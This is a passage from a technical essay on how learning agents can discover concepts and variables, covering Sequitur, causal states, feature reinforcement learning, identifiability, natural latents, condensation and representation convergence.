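Here |S| is the number of strings in S, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on x. The set of all 1,000-bit strings is easy to describe, but the second part takes the full 1,000 bits. If S contains only x, no second part is needed, but describing S takes as long as describing x. When the two sides of the inequality are equal up to the constant, S captures all the regularity in x, and x's position in S is noise. The shortest program for such a set is called an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and it is minimal if no simpler set would do. For most strings with 300 ones, the set of all strings with 300 ones gives a minimal sufficient statistic, so the number of ones captures everything about the string that helps to compress it.

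In this example, the code's designer chose to count ones. Another designer might have counted the places where a bit differs from the previous bit. The general definition removes this choice, since S can be any finite set that a program can list. But no algorithm can find the minimal sufficient statistic of every string.

### Chaining: Sequitur

A count ignores the order of the bits, but Sequitur, an algorithm that Nevill-Manning and Witten introduced in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, creates units from repeated phrases. It reads one symbol at a time and keeps a grammar that reproduces everything it has read. The grammar can't contain the same pair of adjacent symbols more than once, and it must use every rule at least twice.

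Given the sequence abcdbcabcdbc, the algorithm works as follows:

1. After six letters, the pair bc has appeared twice. Sequitur creates the rule B = bc and rewrites the sequence as aBdB.
2. The next three letters, abc, become aB. This pair also occurs at the beginning, so Sequitur creates a rule for it.
3. The tenth letter, d, extends the repeated phrase to aBd. Sequitur creates a rule for the longer phrase and deletes the rule for aB, which now has only one use.
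4. The last two letters become another B. The repeated phrase is now aBdB, and its rule gets the name A.

The finished grammar is

$$S = AA,\qquad A = aBdB,\qquad B = bc$$

The right-hand sides contain eight symbols, compared with twelve in the original. A and B stand for units that nobody listed in advance, and one unit contains the other.

A grammar with fewer symbols than the original sequence can still take more bits. The original sequence uses four letters at 2 bits each, so it takes 24 bits. The grammar uses six different symbols and needs a marker for the end of each rule, so every symbol takes 3 bits, and the total is 33. If the phrase abcdbc occurs four times in a row, the letters take 48 bits and Sequitur's grammar takes 42. As with the count, the new units shorten the description only when there are enough data.

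Nevill-Manning and Witten ran Sequitur on the Bible in three languages without telling it anything about words. It found many whole words, but split "beginning" into "begin" and "ning", and the French "commencement" into "commence" and "ment". An English speaker would probably call the ending "-ing", so the units that compress a text well can differ slightly from the ones people use. Sequitur processed a 760,000-character novel in 16 seconds on a 1990s workstation.

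Sequitur requires discrete symbols and exact repetition. It would not recognise two camera images of the same door as a repeated unit if a single pixel differed. Each of its rules also generates only one string, so the grammar describes what the algorithm has already read and makes no predictions.

### Four operations that can build any theory

Chaining symbols could never produce the noun and verb classes in the invented language described earlier, because a class groups words that can replace one another. Silvescu and Honavar (2011), in *Abstraction Super-structuring Normal Forms*, asked which operations a learner would need to express every possible theory. They found that grouping, chaining and the reverse of each are enough. They call grouping "abstraction" and chaining "super-structuring".

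| Operation | Form of the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | A → BC | a sentence consists of a subject and a predicate |
| Grouping | A → B or A → C | a noun can be "dog" or "cat" |
| Reverse chaining | AB → C | in French, "de" followed by "le" becomes "du" |
| Reverse grouping | A → C and B → C | rain and a sprinkler both lead to wet grass |

In a grammar, terminals are the symbols in the finished string, and nonterminals appear only while the rules are producing it. Silvescu and Honavar treat terminals as observations and nonterminals as hidden variables. Explaining a series of observations then means finding a grammar and a sequence of steps that lead from its start symbol to those observations.

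Grammars with unrestricted rules can generate anything that a computer program can. Silvescu and Honavar prove that the four operations, together with rules that give each observed symbol an internal name, are enough to rewrite any such grammar. They start from an older result that reduces all grammars to a few simple kinds of rule. Two of these kinds must still be converted. They replace a rule AB → CD, which turns one pair into another, with AB → X and X → CD, where X is a new hidden variable. They replace a rule that deletes a symbol A with a set of rules such as YA → Y, in which a neighbouring symbol absorbs A.

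A learner that only chains and groups can name patterns in its observations, but it cannot suppose that hidden variables produced them. Silvescu and Honavar compare this restriction to radical positivism, the view that scientific laws should relate only observable quantities. Such a learner can express only a small part of what programs can. The reverse operations let a learner suppose that an observation has several alternative causes, as with the wet grass, or that two hidden causes produced it together.

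David Hume wrote that only three principles connect our ideas: resemblance, contiguity in time or place, and cause and effect. Silvescu and Honavar match these to grouping, chaining and the two reverse operations, and call their theorem a precise restatement of Hume's claim. The theorem shows less than that, because it concerns what a grammar can express, whereas Hume was describing what leads a mind from one idea to another. The theorem allows a learner to group two symbols that have nothing in common. A reverse rule also doesn't have to describe a real cause, and the paper considers only learners that observe passively.

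The designer of such a learner supplies the four operations and defines which symbols are adjacent. The theorem does not determine which rule to add next. With 1,000 symbols, a learner could chain a million ordered pairs, so it needs a criterion such as description length to choose among them.

### Grouping histories by what they predict

Instead of building variables from smaller pieces, a learner can start with whole histories and ask which differences between them matter. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, present a theory that does this. They contrast it with ordinary pattern recognition, in which a system assigns inputs to categories that somebody chose beforehand. In computational mechanics, two histories h and h′ belong together exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

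$$h\sim h' \iff P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid h')$$

The resulting groups are called causal states, although their definition involves only prediction. A learner that knows the current causal state can predict as well as one that remembers the entire history. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) gives the full proofs that no other grouping with this property needs less memory and that the minimal grouping is unique. Any other grouping that predicts equally well subdivides the causal states, except on histories with probability zero.

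The standard example is the "even process", which produces 0s and 1s so that every unbroken run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. After an even number of consecutive 1s, including none, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After an odd number, it must be 1. A possible sequence is 0110011110110.

To predict this process, a learner has to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. After 0111 the next symbol is certain, but after 01111 it is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Histories with the same parity give the same predictions even if their lengths are very different, so there are only two causal states. The learner can track the current state with one bit of memory, which it sets to "even" after a 0 and flips after a 1. If the data begin with a run of 1s, the learner has to wait for a 0 before it can be sure of the parity. *Agentic Information Theory*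 (2025) represents this initial uncertainty with two extra, temporary states.

The process enters the odd state on half of its steps from the even state, and it always leaves again after one step. It therefore spends two thirds of its time in the even state and one third in the odd state. The average memory this requires is

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 0.92\text{ bits}$$

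No fixed number of recent symbols can replace the parity variable. If a learner sees only the last ten symbols and all of them are 1s, the run may have begun an even or an odd number of steps ago. A longer window makes this rarer but never rules it out. The average losses of ideal predictors with different memories show the difference:

| What the predictor remembers | Cases it has to distinguish | Average loss per symbol |
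|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.918 bits |
| the last 2 symbols | 3 | 0.792 bits |
| the last 4 symbols | 5 | 0.730 bits |
| the last 10 symbols | 11 | 0.675 bits |
| the parity of the current run | 2 | 0.667 bits |

Over 10,000 symbols, the parity variable saves about 2,500 bits compared with having no memory, far more than it takes to describe a two-state machine. The ten-symbol window has nearly as low an average loss, but a learner that uses it must discover separately that another 1 always follows a run of one 1, three 1s, five 1s and so on. The Pacman program's suffix trees have the same limitation.

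Algorithms can find the parity variable from data alone. In *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (2009), two algorithms recovered the correct states when they had enough data for the length of history they examined. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) used a different statistical method and obtained clusters that matched the two states, plus a temporary one. These methods only had to find which histories have the same continuations, without being given a concept of evenness.

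An agent also needs to take its own actions into account. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends causal states to systems that receive inputs. In one example, a device receives a bit at every step and tracks the parity of the current run of 1s in its input. If the parity is even before the bit arrives, the device outputs the bit unchanged, and if it is odd, the device outputs the opposite. Working out the parity from the inputs alone requires remembering the whole run. But the latest input and output together are enough, because the new parity is odd exactly when both are 1. An agent that would need a long memory of its actions to track a variable can therefore sometimes track it from just its latest action and observation.

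Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory assumes that the data are discrete symbols at discrete times and that the probabilities governing the process don't change over time. It defines causal states by the true probabilities, which a learner can only estimate, and some processes have infinitely many of these states. Two histories belong to the same state only if they lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, so a learner with a camera would have to separate two histories whenever the predictions differed in even the smallest visual detail.

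### Keeping only what matters for reward

In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) proposed a way for an agent to ignore such details. The agent looks for a map Φ from histories to states that gives histories "not worth being distinguished" the same state. It then plans with those states using standard methods, as if each state depended only on the previous state and action. In Hutter's example, a robot with a camera does not need to predict every pixel. Small differences in an image don't matter when driving a car, but they matter a great deal when deciding whether a painting is an original or a copy.

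The agent chooses the map with the lowest cost:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi\mid h)=CL(s\mid a)+CL(r\mid s,a)+CL(\Phi)$$

CL stands for code length. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the sequence of states s, given the actions a. The second is the number needed to encode the rewards r, given the states and actions, and the third is the length of the map. If all histories share one state, encoding the states takes no bits, but they don't help predict rewards. If every history has its own state, no state recurs, and the agent can't learn what follows any of them. The lowest total lies between these extremes.

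In Hutter's small example, each observation is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one, so it ranges from 0 to 3. The candidate maps keep the last k observations as the state. For 1,000 steps, Hutter's formulas give approximately these costs:

- k = 0 costs 2,015 bits, because the rewards look like random draws from four values.
- k = 1 costs 2,036 bits. Each state takes 1 bit and leaves two possible rewards, which take another.
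- k = 2 costs 1,096 bits, since the two observations determine the reward.
- k = 3 costs 1,279 bits, because the agent has to estimate many more probabilities and gains nothing from them.

The agent should therefore use pairs of observations as its states, though no single observation contains a pair and pairs appear nowhere in the formula. But remembering one observation (k = 1) gives a slightly longer code than remembering none (k = 0). A search that added one observation at a time and accepted only improvements would never reach pairs, even though they give the shortest code. Hutter suggests a random search that sometimes accepts a worse map, with a probability that halves for every bit the code grows. After 1,000 steps of experience, it would accept the move from k = 0 to k = 1 about once in two million attempts. After ten steps the difference is only about 4 bits, so an agent that begins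 searching early has a much better chance.

Maps that keep only recent observations cannot represent the parity of a run. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) uses a broader class of maps, in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. Such a map needs only two states for the even process.

The designer must give Hutter's method the rewards, a small set of actions and a class of candidate maps. Like Utile Suffix Memory, the method gives the agent no reason to make distinctions irrelevant to reward. Hutter acknowledged that the quantity it minimizes is not an ordinary description length, because it counts bits for the states the map creates but none for the observations. He developed a second version that counts only the rewards, but left open whether it was the right criterion. A single list of states suits only very simple tasks, and Hutter considered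 finding good maps a major open problem.

### Could the shortest program be an opaque tangle?

A person can read the variables these procedures create because a designer restricted descriptions to counts, rules or states. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI have no such restriction. The shortest program that reproduces a history contains almost no redundancy, since otherwise a shorter program could generate it. It might simulate every particle from some starting condition, without any term for a tree, or it might consist of a short decompressor followed by thousands of random-looking bits. Nevill-Manning and Witten similarly called the models of ordinary text compressors "extremely opaque".

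Work on sufficient statistics supports this objection. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) describes "standard" models, which one can construct for any string. A computer lists all the strings that have programs up to a certain length, in the order it finds them. One then cuts the list into blocks of particular sizes, and the block that contains the string is its model. Such a block can do as well as any other set in a two-part code, up to logarithmic error, but its members may have nothing in common except when the computer found them. The number of ones in the earlier string took only about 10 bits, which is within that margin of error, so at this precision the theory cannot distinguish a meaningful count from an arbitrary block.

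*On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) proves that a string's minimal sufficient statistic is enough to work out which programs up to a certain length eventually stop. No general algorithm can decide whether a program stops, and the answer is an unexpected thing to find in a string's "meaningful information". The statistic can also contain noise.

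Vereshchagin and Shen show that a string drawn at random from a simple probability distribution almost always has a simple model that fits it well. The chance that the string is atypical of that distribution by more than 20 bits is at most about one in a million. Some strings have no good simple model, but ordinary random processes are very unlikely to produce them. If such a process generates an agent's history, the agent can therefore expect a simple model of that history to exist, though the shortest program for the history need not make the model explicit.

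A defender of emergence can also reply that a tangled program may still make the right distinctions. Any program that predicts the even process perfectly must give different predictions after odd and even runs of 1s. One could recover the parity variable by varying the history and comparing the predictions, so the variable is present in the program's behavior even if its code is opaque.

This reply works less well in a complicated world, because a causal state combines everything that matters for prediction. Suppose an agent has ten sensors, each following its own independent even process. There are 1,024 causal states, one for each combination of parities, and the list of states does not show that they consist of ten separate variables. Writing out a 1,024-state machine takes far more bits than describing one two-state machine and specifying ten copies. Compression therefore favours separate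 parts when the world consists of parts that behave independently and alike.

However, it favours them only as long as no other arrangement is shorter. Suppose a learner describes a building by storing a typical door P and then recording how each actual door I₁, I₂, … , Iₙ differs from it. One program that generates all of them together can always be about as short:

$$K(P,I_1,\ldots,I_n)\;\le\;K(P)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(I_i\mid P)+O(\log n)$$

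A single program can contain the separate ones, and mixing them may shorten it further. If a learner is free to choose its own prototypes, the shortest description may therefore use one prototype that describes the entire world and has a single instance. Description length alone does not penalise this choice.

Proposals for "modular induction" therefore limit the size of each function to, say, 500 bits. A function can call others defined earlier, and only their names count toward its size. A complicated object then has to consist of simpler ones, much as Sequitur's A contains B. But a short function can be an interpreter that runs its input as a program. The limit does not apply to inputs, so the learner could put the whole tangle there. A lower limit might exclude any single function that does this, but several small functions could still form an interpreter together. Limiting the inputs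 as well would prevent the learner from describing complicated things that have no simpler parts.

Silvescu and Honavar's theorem does not close this gap. They prefer grammars to Turing machines because grammars have named parts that a learner can reuse. But the four operations can express every program, including tangled ones whose nonterminals represent only the internal workings of some machine.

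Vereshchagin and Shen discuss two more restrictive remedies. One is to allow only sets from a chosen family, which excludes arbitrary blocks but requires someone to choose the family. The other is to accept only "strong" models, which can be computed from the data by a short program that halts on every input. The number of ones passes this test because a short program can count the ones in any string. The test rules out many strange models without anyone having to specify a property, though Vereshchagin and Shen still see a large gap between their theory and practical machine learning.

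Separable concepts therefore need more than a preference for short descriptions. The designer can provide the rest by restricting the form of descriptions, without supplying any particular concept. Limited computing time may have a similar effect, because a learner that cannot search every program can shorten later searches by naming concepts and keeping them as separate, reusable parts.

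## Would different learners arrive at the same concepts?

If an agent's concepts come from its data, two agents that receive the same data should end up with the same concepts, even if their priors differ. But in some simple cases, agents that only observe provably end up with different concepts, however long they watch.

### Variables that no data can identify

Suppose two independent hidden variables, x and y, produce the pair of numbers that a sensor reports at every step. Both have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so their joint density is

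$$p(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}$$

The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many pairs looks like a round cloud. One learner might describe the cloud in terms of x and y. Another might use the same axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$u=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{y-x}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Both learners assign the same probability to every possible set of observations, so no evidence can favour either description. Green and grue, by contrast, lead to different predictions after time t.

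Gaussian variables are an exception. If x and y take values evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and its sides show where the axes are. After a turn of 45 degrees, u can reach its maximum only when v is 0, so u and v are no longer independent. Comon proved in 1994 that a learner can recover independent variables from any reversible linear mixture of them, apart from their order and scale, if at most one is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces this to the fact that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both sums is Gaussian. Statisticians call hidden variables identifiable when the data, given such assumptions, determine them up to trivial relabelling.

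Cameras and most other sensors mix hidden variables in nonlinear ways, and then independence is never enough. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 with a construction that Darmois had devised in the early 1950s. Take the heights and weights of a large population. Replace each person's height X₁ with its percentile, and each weight X₂ with its percentile among people of exactly that height:

$$y_1=P(X_1\le x_1),\qquad y_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1)$$

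At every height, y₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so knowing y₁ doesn't help predict y₂. The two variables are independent, and together they determine height and weight. But one could equally well have started with weight, or with some mixture of height and weight. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out that any such mixture could therefore pass for an independent component.

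### The disentanglement experiments

In the 2010s, many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the natural variables of images by learning "disentangled" representations, in which a change in one factor, such as an object's position, changes only one of the learned numbers. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary data. For any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a density, infinitely many reversible transformations mix the variables completely but leave their joint distribution unchanged. A model with the mixed variables produces the same images as a model with the original ones, so a learner that sees only images can't determine which variables are the original ones.

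They also tested how much this mattered in practice. They used six methods that train a network to compress an image into ten numbers and reconstruct it, while pushing the ten numbers towards independence. They trained more than 12,000 networks, combining each method with six strengths of that push and seven collections of simple images, and using 50 random starting points for each combination.

The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Without knowing the true factors, the researchers could not reliably tell which networks were good from anything they measured. They also tried reusing the settings that had scored best elsewhere, but when both the images and the scoring rule changed, those settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials. These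 networks were small by today's standards, but the theorem applies to networks of any size.

A preference for short descriptions can break the tie between models that fit the data equally well, because a model with mixed variables usually has to include the instructions for mixing them. But the instructions for a 45-degree rotation may take only a few bits, and the rotated axes might have the shorter description on another universal machine. The choice would then depend on the prior, however much data the learner had.

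### What restores identifiability

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that recovering identifiability requires extra structure. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) explains that one way is to observe something else that changes how the hidden variables behave, such as the time, the surroundings or a class label. Suppose that in the Gaussian example x has a variance of 4 by day and 1 by night, while y has a variance of 1 by day and 4 by night. A learner with only daytime data could rescale both variables to variance 1 and turn the axes as before, but the turned variables would be correlated at night. Only the original axes give independent variables at both times.

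An interaction history comes with time stamps, so an agent may already have this kind of help, and one that can intervene may create such differences itself. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes sparsity, which roughly means that each hidden variable affects only some of the observed ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* shows that comparing several classes of observations can reveal hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough. A designer who builds in one of these assumptions restricts what the agent can learn, but does not have to know which variables the agent will find.

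### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that another learner's model contains its concept. They assume that both learners make the same predictions and divide their observations into the same parts. A latent variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, the parts are independent of one another.
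- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out the latent.

The even process, in which every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, provides an exact example. If we cut a long sequence into a past and a future, the causal state is the parity of the number of 1s between the last 0 and the cut. This parity meets the mediation condition because, once it is known, the rest of the past doesn't help to predict the future. It meets the redundancy condition because we can find it from either part alone by counting the 1s between the cut and the nearest 0. The two counts add up to an even number, so they are both odd or both even.

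The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. In the exact case, the proof takes only a few steps. Let Λ satisfy mediation between two parts X₁ and X₂, and let N satisfy redundancy, so that

$$N=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both always equal N, so N is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so N has only one possible value once Λ is known.

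For example, a learner that tracks the exact length of the current run can always calculate the parity from it. If two learners both have natural latents for the same parts, each can calculate the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents can always be calculated from another learner's latent, provided that latent satisfies mediation. The other learner might use the whole of X₁ or the whole of X₂ as its latent, since both satisfy mediation trivially. A latent that can be calculated in either case must be recoverable from each part alone.

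### Two Solomonoff predictors in a bar

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same idea to description lengths in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. A customer and a bartender both predict by Solomonoff's method. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink on another table and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing to a drawing on the menu, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. Their agreement is puzzling because a single example fits countless categories, such as blue drinks or drinks with 10% alcohol.

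Suppose that the room contains ten glasses of this drink, and that the shortest description of any one glass takes 1,000 bits. Of these, 300 bits give the recipe, and 700 describe details such as the bubbles in that particular glass. The shortest description of all ten together states the recipe once and takes 7,300 bits. In this setting, a string Λ is a natural latent if it meets the following conditions, up to a small error:

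1. Λ and a separate remainder for each glass together form a shortest description of all ten glasses.
2. For every glass, Λ and a remainder together form a shortest description of that glass alone.

If Λ left out 50 bits of the recipe, all ten remainders would have to include them, and the joint description would be 450 bits too long. If Λ contained 50 bits about the bubbles in one glass, those bits would be wasted in the description of any other. Λ must therefore contain the recipe and almost nothing else. The customer's string Λ_c and the bartender's string Λ_b then carry the same information:

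$$K(\Lambda_c\mid\Lambda_b)\approx 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad K(\Lambda_b\mid\Lambda_c)\approx 0$$

Here K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when it receives b.

If the bar serves several kinds of drink, both predictors look for a way to sort the glasses into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. There can be only one such sorting, because glasses that share information have to be in the same group. Pointing to one glass therefore identifies its group.

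The story assumes that both predictors use the same universal machine and the same relevant background knowledge. If their machines differ, the errors can grow by the length of the translators between them. With 500-bit translators, the theorem would guarantee nothing about a 300-bit recipe. The story also assumes that both predictors already divide the room into individual drinks. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption their most egregious simplification. Forming the concept of a separate object may be at least as hard as sorting objects into kinds.

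### How often natural latents exist

Exact natural latents require some quantity that is always the same in every part, as parity is in the even process. Most real data have no such quantity, so the useful cases are approximate. For example, in a gas at a steady temperature, any sizeable chunk has nearly the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are almost independent once that temperature is known.

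In the Tiger game that the MC-AIXI-CTW program played, whether the tiger's position is a good approximate natural latent depends on how the sounds are grouped into parts. The sounds are independent given the tiger's position, so mediation holds. But a single sound is right only 85% of the time, which leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the position, so redundancy fails if each part is one sound. If each part consists of ten sounds, the majority indicates the correct door about 99% of the time, and the position becomes a good approximate natural latent.

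The theorem tolerates small errors of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By their theorem, the coin's bias then determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. They make no general claim about how common such situations are, and they warn in their essay on the bar that a given set of observations may have no natural latent.

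### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share, but most things share different information with different neighbours. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers many latents at once. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* compares it to organising an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The only goal is to minimise the total length of the notebooks fetched, so it helps to put information that several answers share into its own notebook.

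In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in which a coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen at random from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic and the three choices make up four bits. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch under different filing systems.

| Filing system | Question about word 1 | Question about words 1 and 2 | Question about all three words |
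|---|---|---|---|
| each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| everything in one block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| topic once, and each choice separately | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| information the answer contains | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The block and the system with a separate topic both take four bits in total, so ordinary compression does not distinguish between them. Condensation favours the separate topic because with it the clerk never has to fetch unnecessary bits. This addresses the problem that the shortest program may be too tangled to understand.

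Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if answering any possible question takes exactly as many bits as the answer contains. The main theorem is that any two perfect condensations of the same variables match. For each group of variables, the latents that contribute to the whole group in one condensation determine the corresponding latents in the other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theorem.

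The conditions are demanding here too. Every latent must be recoverable from any one of the variables it contributes to. If "crane" could appear under both the animal topic and the tool topic, the topic could not be recovered from that word, and no perfect condensation would exist. Demski notes that for some data there isn't even an approximate one. Eisenstat has weaker versions of the theorem for imperfect cases, but *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes remaining problems with ordinary visual scenes. A branch is part of a tree's shape, so it is unclear whether a learner should be able to infer the tree's shape without seeing the branch. In a random walk, two learners may divide time into intervals at different points. Each variable in one description then corresponds to a few variables in the other, with no exact match.

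Demski also describes an algorithmic version, in which the notebooks are strings measured by their actual length. The clerk uses the notebook with every tag to work out how to read the others, so it serves as a shared language. Neither version counts the work of finding a good filing system or calculating an answer from the notebooks. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, but did not test whether two systems with good scores have the same concepts.

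Both theories start with data that someone has already divided into parts. In an interaction history, the interface divides the data into time steps and sensor channels, which may be enough for simple variables but does not identify the drinks in a camera image. Eisenstat's variables can be concepts that a learner already has, so his theory may be better at explaining how agents build further concepts than how they get their first ones.

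### Simplicity as symmetry

*Compositional Symmetry as Compression* (Ruffini, 2026) starts from transformations instead of shared information. A film of a cup turning on a table is compressible because one model of the cup and one angle per frame are enough to produce it. Ruffini proposes that natural data generally have this structure, built from a few continuous transformations layered on one another, and treats the structure as a form of the simplicity that Solomonoff's prior favours. An agent that tracks such data accurately must then be equivariant, meaning that its internal state changes in step with the transformation. Two agents watching the cup would both need something that behaves like an angle, though they might measure it from different starting points.

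This argument assumes that the world has such symmetries. Symmetry can also prevent agreement, as in the round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. In *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups* (2023), simulated agents each formed their own representation of a simple environment. These differed somewhat, but a common representation extracted from the whole group captured much more of the environment's symmetry.

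### Do separately trained networks converge?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from large neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. One of their tests uses 1,024 Wikipedia images with matching texts. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each text. For each image, they find the ten other images closest to it in the vision model, then count how many of the matching texts are among the ten closest to its own text in the language model. Unrelated models would have an overlap of about 1% by chance. The overlap tended to be larger for more capable models.

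*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was a statistical artefact. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items give high scores even to random data if each item has many coordinates. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of an accidental match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which text belonged to which image and measured how much similarity remained.

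Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the models' similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under one widely used overall measure of similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

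*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the overall arrangement converges too, if one again ignores exact distances. The researchers connected all 1,024 items in each model using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted how many links two models shared. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the scores rose with model size much as the scores for shared neighbours did.

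They then gave less weight to neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the models. When a difference of about 10% reduced the weight to 37%, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values. When a 1% difference reduced the weight by the same amount, the scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. A stricter test is bound to lower scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank. This pattern is compatible with natural latents, since two learners can each calculate the other's latent even if they place its values at different distances.

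Philosophical critics question what such scores can show. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the shared reality as a probability distribution over events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what an internal state represents. A state that responds to horses and sometimes to cows at night might represent horses, or anything that is either a horse or a cow at night. Finding that state in two networks would not show which of these it represents.

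*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by assuming that images, texts and other data all come from one hidden space, and that learning reverses the process that generated them. In that form, the hypothesis faces the difficulty that Hyvärinen and Pajunen identified, because a learner can reverse an unknown nonlinear process only with further assumptions, such as sparsity.

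Shared training conditions may also explain much of the similarity. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence to similar training data, scale and objectives. Some of the vision models in these tests learned from captions or category labels, which convey human concepts directly. Others, such as DINOv2 and MAE, learned from images alone and still agreed with the language models more than chance would predict. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and all the models in the 204 pairs share one neural network architecture, the transformer. The tests therefore can't show how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from human selection or a shared inductive bias.

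Training the same architecture on the same data does not guarantee the same variables, either. Locatello and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting points, and some separated the factors in the images much better than others. Neighbour scores might miss such a difference, because rotating a representation's axes together leaves every distance unchanged. Two networks could therefore give every item the same neighbours even if no single variable in one matched any variable in the other.

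## What does acting add to observing?

The networks in these comparisons learned from images and texts that people had collected. An agent can also change something and see what happens. This can settle questions that a recording leaves open, such as which of two variables causes the other.

### Cause and effect in a recording

Suppose a learner watches two lamps, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. X may cause Y, with X switching at random and Y copying it with 90% reliability, or Y may cause X in the same way. Under both explanations, the lamps are both on 45% of the time, both off 45% of the time, and each on alone 5% of the time, so both compress a recording to about 1.47 bits per pair of readings. If the learner's language treats the two lamps alike, the explanations are also equally long, because swapping the names turns one into the other.

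Now suppose the agent gets a switch for X and tosses a coin to decide each setting. If X causes Y, the lamps will still match in 90% of trials. If Y causes X, the switch overrides Y's influence, so they will match in only 50%. When X is the cause, the average evidence from one trial is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

If X causes Y, the expected result of twenty trials is 18 matches, which gives odds of roughly 1,500 to 1 in favour of X causing Y. If Y causes X, each trial gives about 0.74 bits of evidence on average, and ten matches in twenty trials give odds of about 27,000 to 1 in favour of Y causing X.

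A hidden switch that controls both lamps would also explain the recording. If the agent set X, the lamps would then match 50% of the time, just as they would if Y caused X. To tell the two explanations apart, the agent has to set Y as well. The lamps will then match 90% of the time only if Y causes X.

The agent must not look at Y before it sets X, because if it always set X to match Y, the lamps would agree under every explanation. It must also distinguish setting X from observing X. In the recording, Y is on in 90% of the cases where X is on, whichever lamp is the cause. If the agent used this figure to predict its own trials, it would expect 90% agreement under both explanations, so the trials could never favour one of them. The probability of Y is usually written P(Y | X) after observing X and P(Y | do(X)) after setting X.

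### Ortega's universal induction over interactions

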